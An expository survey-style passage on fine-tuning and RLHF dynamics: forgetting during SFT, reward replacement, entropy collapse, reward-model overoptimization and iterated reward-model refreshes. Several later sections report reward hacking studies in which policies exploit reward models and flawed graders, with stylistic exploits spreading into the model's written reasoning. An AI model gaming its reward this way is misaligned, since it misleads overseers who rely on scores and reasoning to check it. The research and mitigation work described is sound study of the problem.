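If fresh answers protect old abilities, SFT should cause less forgetting when the model periodically rewrites its training answers. Chen and colleagues tested this with Iterative-SFT, which generates new answers at the start of each pass through the data and keeps the correct ones. On instruction following and knowledge questions, two Qwen models roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Generating answers once per pass takes less compute than generating them at every step, but the method still needs a way to check which answers are correct.

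*TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for checking. Its method, trajectory-mixed supervision, first runs SFT as usual and saves ten checkpoints. Each checkpoint answers every training prompt. A fresh copy of the starting model then trains on one quarter original answers and three quarters checkpoint answers. Some of the checkpoint answers will be wrong, since the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model in one experiment solved only 48.1 percent of the mathematics problems before training.

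Khan and colleagues report that TMS retained more than ordinary SFT and Iterative-SFT, though less than reinforcement learning. It also preserved more variety. After training on mathematics with TMS, the model solved 74.0 percent of problems within 100 attempts, compared with 66.0 percent after SFT and 73.9 percent after GRPO. Accuracy on the first attempt was nearly equal. TMS requires an extra training run and ten generated answers per prompt.

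They attribute forgetting to the model drifting away from the fixed answers as training continues, which shows up as a rising loss on held-out examples. But in their own measurements of ordinary SFT, much of the forgetting happened before that loss began to rise. The held-out loss fell until step 1,000 and then rose. Accuracy on a separate science test fell from 66.9 to 52.3 percent by step 1,000 and to 45.2 percent by step 5,000, so about two thirds of the drop came while the held-out loss was still improving. Stopping SFT at its lowest held-out loss would not have prevented most of the drop.

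Another option is self-distillation, which keeps the data on-policy without a separate reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues have the model write its own answers, while a second copy, with a demonstration in its prompt, provides the training signal. In Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's analysis, the method preserves the model's old behaviour if the demonstrations influence the second copy strongly enough.

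Anchored Learning leaves the training data fixed and moves the target instead. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, first train an ordinary SFT model, then go back to the base model and move it towards the SFT model in rounds. In one version, the target for each round is

$$q_t = (1-\alpha)\,p_t + \alpha\,p_{\text{SFT}}$$

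where p_t is the current policy and α is a fixed share. If the base model gives an answer a probability of 0.1, the SFT model gives it 0.9, and α is 0.2, the first two targets are 0.26 and 0.39. Each round therefore asks for a limited change, much as loss smoothing does.

Wang and colleagues report that models trained with SFT on school mathematics or medical calculations lost more than 53 percent of their earlier performance, while models trained with Anchored Learning lost less than 5 percent and learned the new task nearly as well. They also prove that if the model fitted each round of Anchored Learning perfectly, it would eventually give the same answers as the SFT model on the training prompts. If so, the benefit must come from stopping before that point or from reaching similar answers with weights that behave differently on other prompts.

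## Replacing the reward during language-model training

Developers can also change the reward partway through reinforcement learning while keeping the same prompts and algorithm. They may retrain the model that scores the answers, add a second grader, or repair a checking program that accepted wrong solutions. This is a signal shift, but Patil and colleagues did not test it in a language model.

When a program can't check the answers, the score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. It gives an answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and training fits the scores to the choices through the Bradley-Terry formula:

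$$P(y^{+}\text{ preferred to }y^{-}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-}))}}$$

People are expected to prefer an answer that scores one point higher than another 73 percent of the time, and one that scores three points higher 95 percent of the time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls such a reward "at best a proxy objective".

### Why a new reward may have no effect

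Suppose a model answers a prompt with A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, and the old reward scores A one point higher. With a KL penalty of weight 0.25, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of B by e⁻⁴, which reduces B's probability to 0.8 percent. The developers then switch to a new reward that scores B as 1 and A as 0.

If B has a probability of 0.01, a group of eight answers includes it with probability 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7 percent. The other groups contain only A, so they give GRPO no gradient. Although A gets the lowest possible score under the new reward, these groups contain no higher-scoring answer to compare it with.

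| Probability of B | Groups of 8 that contain B | Groups of 64 that contain B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |

Even when B does appear, progress is slow at first. If the policy chooses between A and B using a single adjustable score, then with small steps the probability p of B grows on average at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². Going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about eight times as long as going from 0.1 to 0.5, and starting from 0.001 takes about nine times as long as starting from 0.01. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) notes that GRPO and PPO make no progress if rewarded answers almost never appear.

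A reward model rarely gives two differently worded answers exactly the same score, so a group without B still produces an update, but it only shifts probability among versions of A. The original GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half a group scores 0.500 and the other half 0.501, the advantages are −1 and 1, the same as for scores of 0 and 1.

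Loss smoothing would probably not help here. Blending the two losses amounts to blending the two rewards, and if the new reward has weight α, A leads B by (1 − α) − α = 1 − 2α points. While α is below one half, A still scores higher, so without a KL penalty B would keep getting rarer. The source objective in this example removes the one answer that the target phase needs, whereas in the earlier cases it protected something the target phase needed.

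### How much variety reinforcement learning removes

The stall depends on how far the old reward has narrowed the model's answers. Researchers usually track this with entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when the model always gives the same answer. For A and B, entropy falls from 0.61 at the start to 0.06 when B's probability has dropped to 1 percent.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first token in each answer fell steadily during reinforcement learning, and that the answers became more alike in meaning and style. Training on the high-reward half of the data left the model with much lower entropy than training on the low-reward half, so the narrowing seems to come mainly from growing confidence in answers that already score well. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a similar process across problems, in which training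 on the model's own answers disproportionately reinforces answers to problems it could already solve and reduces the total number it can solve.

Entropy can fall very quickly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a run in which entropy went from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps and the output shrank to four tokens. The job kept running and the loss kept changing, so there was no outward sign of failure. The model could rarely produce a correct answer in that run, so most groups had only zero rewards.

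*STARE* (2026) reports that raising the sampling temperature only delays the collapse, after which the answers within a group become alike and further steps stop being useful. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities before the model draws an answer. For single-token answers, a temperature of 1.5 would raise the probability of B from 1 to 4.5 percent, and 31 percent of groups of eight would then contain it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a fixed entropy bonus isn't enough to prevent the collapse either.

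Recovering variety also seems harder than keeping it. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights answered 64 multiple-choice questions with single letters, which let the researchers compute its probabilities exactly. The reward favoured the majority answer among the model's own samples, and a bonus favoured variety. At some strengths of the bonus, a model that started with varied answers kept them, but a model that had already collapsed did not recover. Only a stronger bonus restored its variety. Both models had the same reward, so the experiment doesn't test reward replacement, but it does show that the starting policy alone can determine whether training makes progress.

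Training can sometimes recover from collapse. In *Long-MDR* (2026), research agents stopped improving after a sharp drop in entropy. The researchers went back to a checkpoint and resumed with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate, and the reward rose to a new plateau. They advise against using a strong bonus from the start, because the model already explores enough then and the extra pressure can keep it from using what it finds.

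However, low entropy doesn't by itself predict a stall. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that average entropy also falls when a model stops making mistakes or drops redundant phrases. Average entropy doesn't show whether the answers that disappeared include those the new reward will score highly, which matters when the reward is about to change.

Developers who know in advance that the reward will change can reward variety first. *ExpLang* (2026) does this for models that can reason in several languages. During the first quarter of training, a bonus favours languages the model has used too little, and a different bonus then replaces it. The KL penalty applies only in the second stage and is meant to slow the return to a few languages. Because the reward and the penalty change together, this design can't isolate the effect of the reward.

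### How a reward model becomes wrong without changing

A reward model's accuracy also depends on the policy. The reward model learns from answers that the starting policy generated. As the policy changes, its answers become unlike those in the training data, so the reward model's errors grow even though its weights stay the same.

For example, suppose x is the length of an answer, measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average, and the starting answers follow a standard bell curve. People like longer answers up to a point, and the true quality is x − 0.1x². The reward model can only fit a straight line. On the starting answers, the line with the smallest squared error has a slope of 1, and more data would not change that. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy under this reward is the same bell curve moved to a mean length of m = 1/β, so weakening the penalty moves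 it further.

| Mean length m | KL divergence from start | Gain in reward-model score | Gain in true quality | Slope of the best line for current answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 32 | 8 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 0 | −1 |

In overoptimization, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality rises, peaks and returns to where it began. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made such curves the standard way to study the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized a policy against a smaller model and compared the two models' scores. The size of the policy did not affect the shape of the curve, but larger reward models and more preference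 data reduced overoptimization.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove that more data cannot fully solve this problem when the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. Even with unlimited labels, the reward model converges to the best fit for the starting policy's answers, which is generally not the best fit for the current policy's answers after the first update. In the example, a reward model that could fit a parabola would not have this problem.

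Their remedy retrains the reward model on the old labels but gives each pair a new weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)\,\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y^{+}\mid x)\,\pi_{0}(y^{-}\mid x)}$$

Here π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting one. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to give one answer and half as likely to give the other, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. This weighting needs no new labels. Ackermann and colleagues report clear improvements over standard methods on summarization and on a chatbot task.

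The method works only for limited shifts, because a few pairs soon carry nearly all the weight as the shift grows. For larger shifts, someone has to label new answers. In the length example, 10,000 old answers are as useful as about 3,700 fresh ones when m is 1, about 180 when m is 2, and only one when m is 3. Ackermann and colleagues suggest raising the weights to a power below 1 to flatten them, which makes the estimate less noisy but also corrects less of the shift.

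### What to keep when the reward model is refreshed

Companies commonly collect new labels on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested what should carry over from one round to the next. Their policy had 410 million weights, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion weights supplied the preferences in place of people. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most methods with eight random seeds.

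| What carries over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything was clearly best, and sampling slightly beat the latest round alone |
| Reward models | Latest, mean score of all, lowest score of all, or averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models; the mean and lowest scores gained most from larger ones |
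| Starting policy | SFT model, last policy, or a point between earlier policies | The SFT model was the most reliable, and the last policy did not recover |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence with every way of combining preference data, provided each round started from the SFT model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. With a stronger penalty, the policies would have drifted less, and the choice of what to keep might have mattered less.

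The length example suggests why the old preferences still help. Suppose the policy has reached a mean length of 8, and the developers fit a new line to those answers alone. The slope is −0.6, which is right for that policy. But if they restart from the SFT model, the same line rewards shorter answers when people would still like longer ones. Fitting equal numbers of old and new answers gives a slope of 0.2, which at least correctly favors longer answers at the start. Real reward models are more flexible than a line, and in the experiment even the latest data alone beat the first round. The amount of data probably mattered too, since by the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as the others.

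Restarting from the SFT model discards all earlier policy training, but it worked much better than continuing from the last policy. The continued policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the SFT model improved every round with the same method of sampling preference data. Wolf and colleagues attribute the continued policy's failure to falling entropy, which is the stall described above. In the example with two answers, restarting returns B's probability to 0.3, so 94 percent of groups of eight contain it.

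This is the most direct evidence that a better reward can fail to repair a policy, but it doesn't prove that lost variety was the cause. The last policy had also learned answers that the gold model scored poorly, and a restart removes both problems. Starting from a point between earlier policies steadily improved the average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. A run that raised entropy without otherwise changing the policy would help separate the two explanations.

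Refreshing the reward model worked less well in a larger and more realistic experiment. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 35 billion weights to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The reward-model score rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the score on an outside benchmark of counselling conversations peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The researchers then built about 15,000 new pairs, each containing a good reply and one that showed a known exploit, and retrained the reward model on these together with the original 30,000 or so pairs.

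With the retrained reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs had risen only from 78.48 to 78.61 percent, so this usual check did not show how well the model would withstand optimization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that updating the evaluator along with the policy reduces the mismatch between them but isn't enough if both converge on a new, harder-to-detect form of the same problem.

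### Adding penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues also tried a remedy that changes the reward while the policy is still training. Every five steps, a second language model looks through recent answers for habits that the reward model seems to favour, and may write a new penalty. A third model checks every answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\,\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

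where h_j is 1 if the answer shows habit j and 0 otherwise. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it any more.

With these penalties, the final counselling score was 3.80, compared with 3.37 without them. On a second task, creative writing, the final benchmark score was 60.5 with the penalties and 54.8 without. The model that proposed the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but the gap was similar when a different model, Kimi K3, did the grading (4.06 to 3.54). The method's inventors ran these tests themselves and trained on only one task at a time. The counselling data and reward model are private.

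The policy adapted to these changes of reward. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. With penalties, it grew in the same way until one covered the habit, which then became much rarer. When 60 percent of replies begin with "Okay", a group of 16 will contain replies both with and without it more than 99.9 percent of the time, so the advantages can reflect the difference. If 99 percent of replies had the habit, only 15 percent of groups would contain an exception. A correction therefore works best early, before training on the old reward has removed the alternatives.

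### When a faulty reward affects more than it scores

A habit that earns reward on some prompts can spread to prompts where it makes no sense. By the end of the creative-writing run without penalties, almost all stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. Baldo and colleagues measured this spread on prompts the model had not trained on. On new counselling conversations, more than 90 percent of replies showed at least one of the habits on the penalty list, and the average reply showed more than four.

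The effect also reached the reasoning that the model writes before each story, although the reward model scored only the finished story. The share of reasoning passages that named the online forum from which the prompts came rose from 1 to 59 percent. Baldo and colleagues suggest that patterns move between the reasoning and the story because the reasoning is part of the context from which the model writes its answer. The policy-gradient update can also raise the probability of whatever reasoning came before a well-scored answer, whether or not that reasoning contributed. A faulty reward can therefore also distort the reasoning that people read to check on a model.

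These changes in style and theme occurred within a single task. They do not show that rewarding a model for a shortcut in one kind of work makes it less trustworthy in another, which would be a much more serious form of spread.

Holding the policy near its starting point limits such changes, but it can also limit useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained against a flawed grader exploited the flaw in 49.8 percent of cases under the prompt used for training. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the exploit but also most of the useful learning, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. A KL penalty measures only how far the policy has moved, so it penalizes new skills as well as new exploits. An alternative in the same study penalizes answers that the starting model would rarely give in its default role. It suppressed the exploit under all four prompts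 tested and kept the gain in accuracy.

### When the preferences themselves change

Wolf and colleagues' gold model had the same preferences in all four rounds, so every old label remained correct. Real preferences can change, for instance when regulations change or developers discover a new kind of failure. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, distinguishes two problems that this creates. In alignment forgetting, a model loses a behaviour that it should still have. In alignment conflict, two norms apply but can't both be satisfied. According to the survey, most current methods address only forgetting.

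The usual measure can't distinguish a loss from an intended change. With a_{k,i} for the score on task i after training on task k, and T tasks in all, the forgetting rate is

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\;\max_{i\le k<T}\big(a_{k,i}-a_{T,i}\big)$$

which is the average drop from the best earlier score to the final one. Suppose a first set of preferences taught an assistant to refuse questions about drug doses, and it refused 90 percent of them. A later update for hospital staff rewards answering, and refusals fall to 40 percent. The formula counts 50 points of forgetting, although the update was meant to reduce refusals. Whether anything went wrong depends on who is asking and on which rule should apply to them.

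Keeping all the old data, which worked best in the four-round experiment, can then be harmful. If labelers chose the refusal in half the pairs for a prompt and the answer in the other half, the Bradley-Terry formula fits the data best when both responses have the same score, so the reward model learns to favor neither. Giving the reward model information about the user would let it learn both preferences, but only if the old data includes whom each preference was for.

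Chen and colleagues therefore describe successive preference updates as a problem of arbitration as well as retention. Developers must decide how much weight to give new preferences against old ones, whether safety rules should override local preferences, and when different groups of users should get different behaviour. The survey found no dedicated benchmark that includes such conflicts. Pretraining mostly adds facts, and people can usually agree on whether a model still gets them right. But they may disagree about whether behaviour learned from older preferences was worth keeping, and until they settle that, a drop in the old score can't be classed as forgetting.
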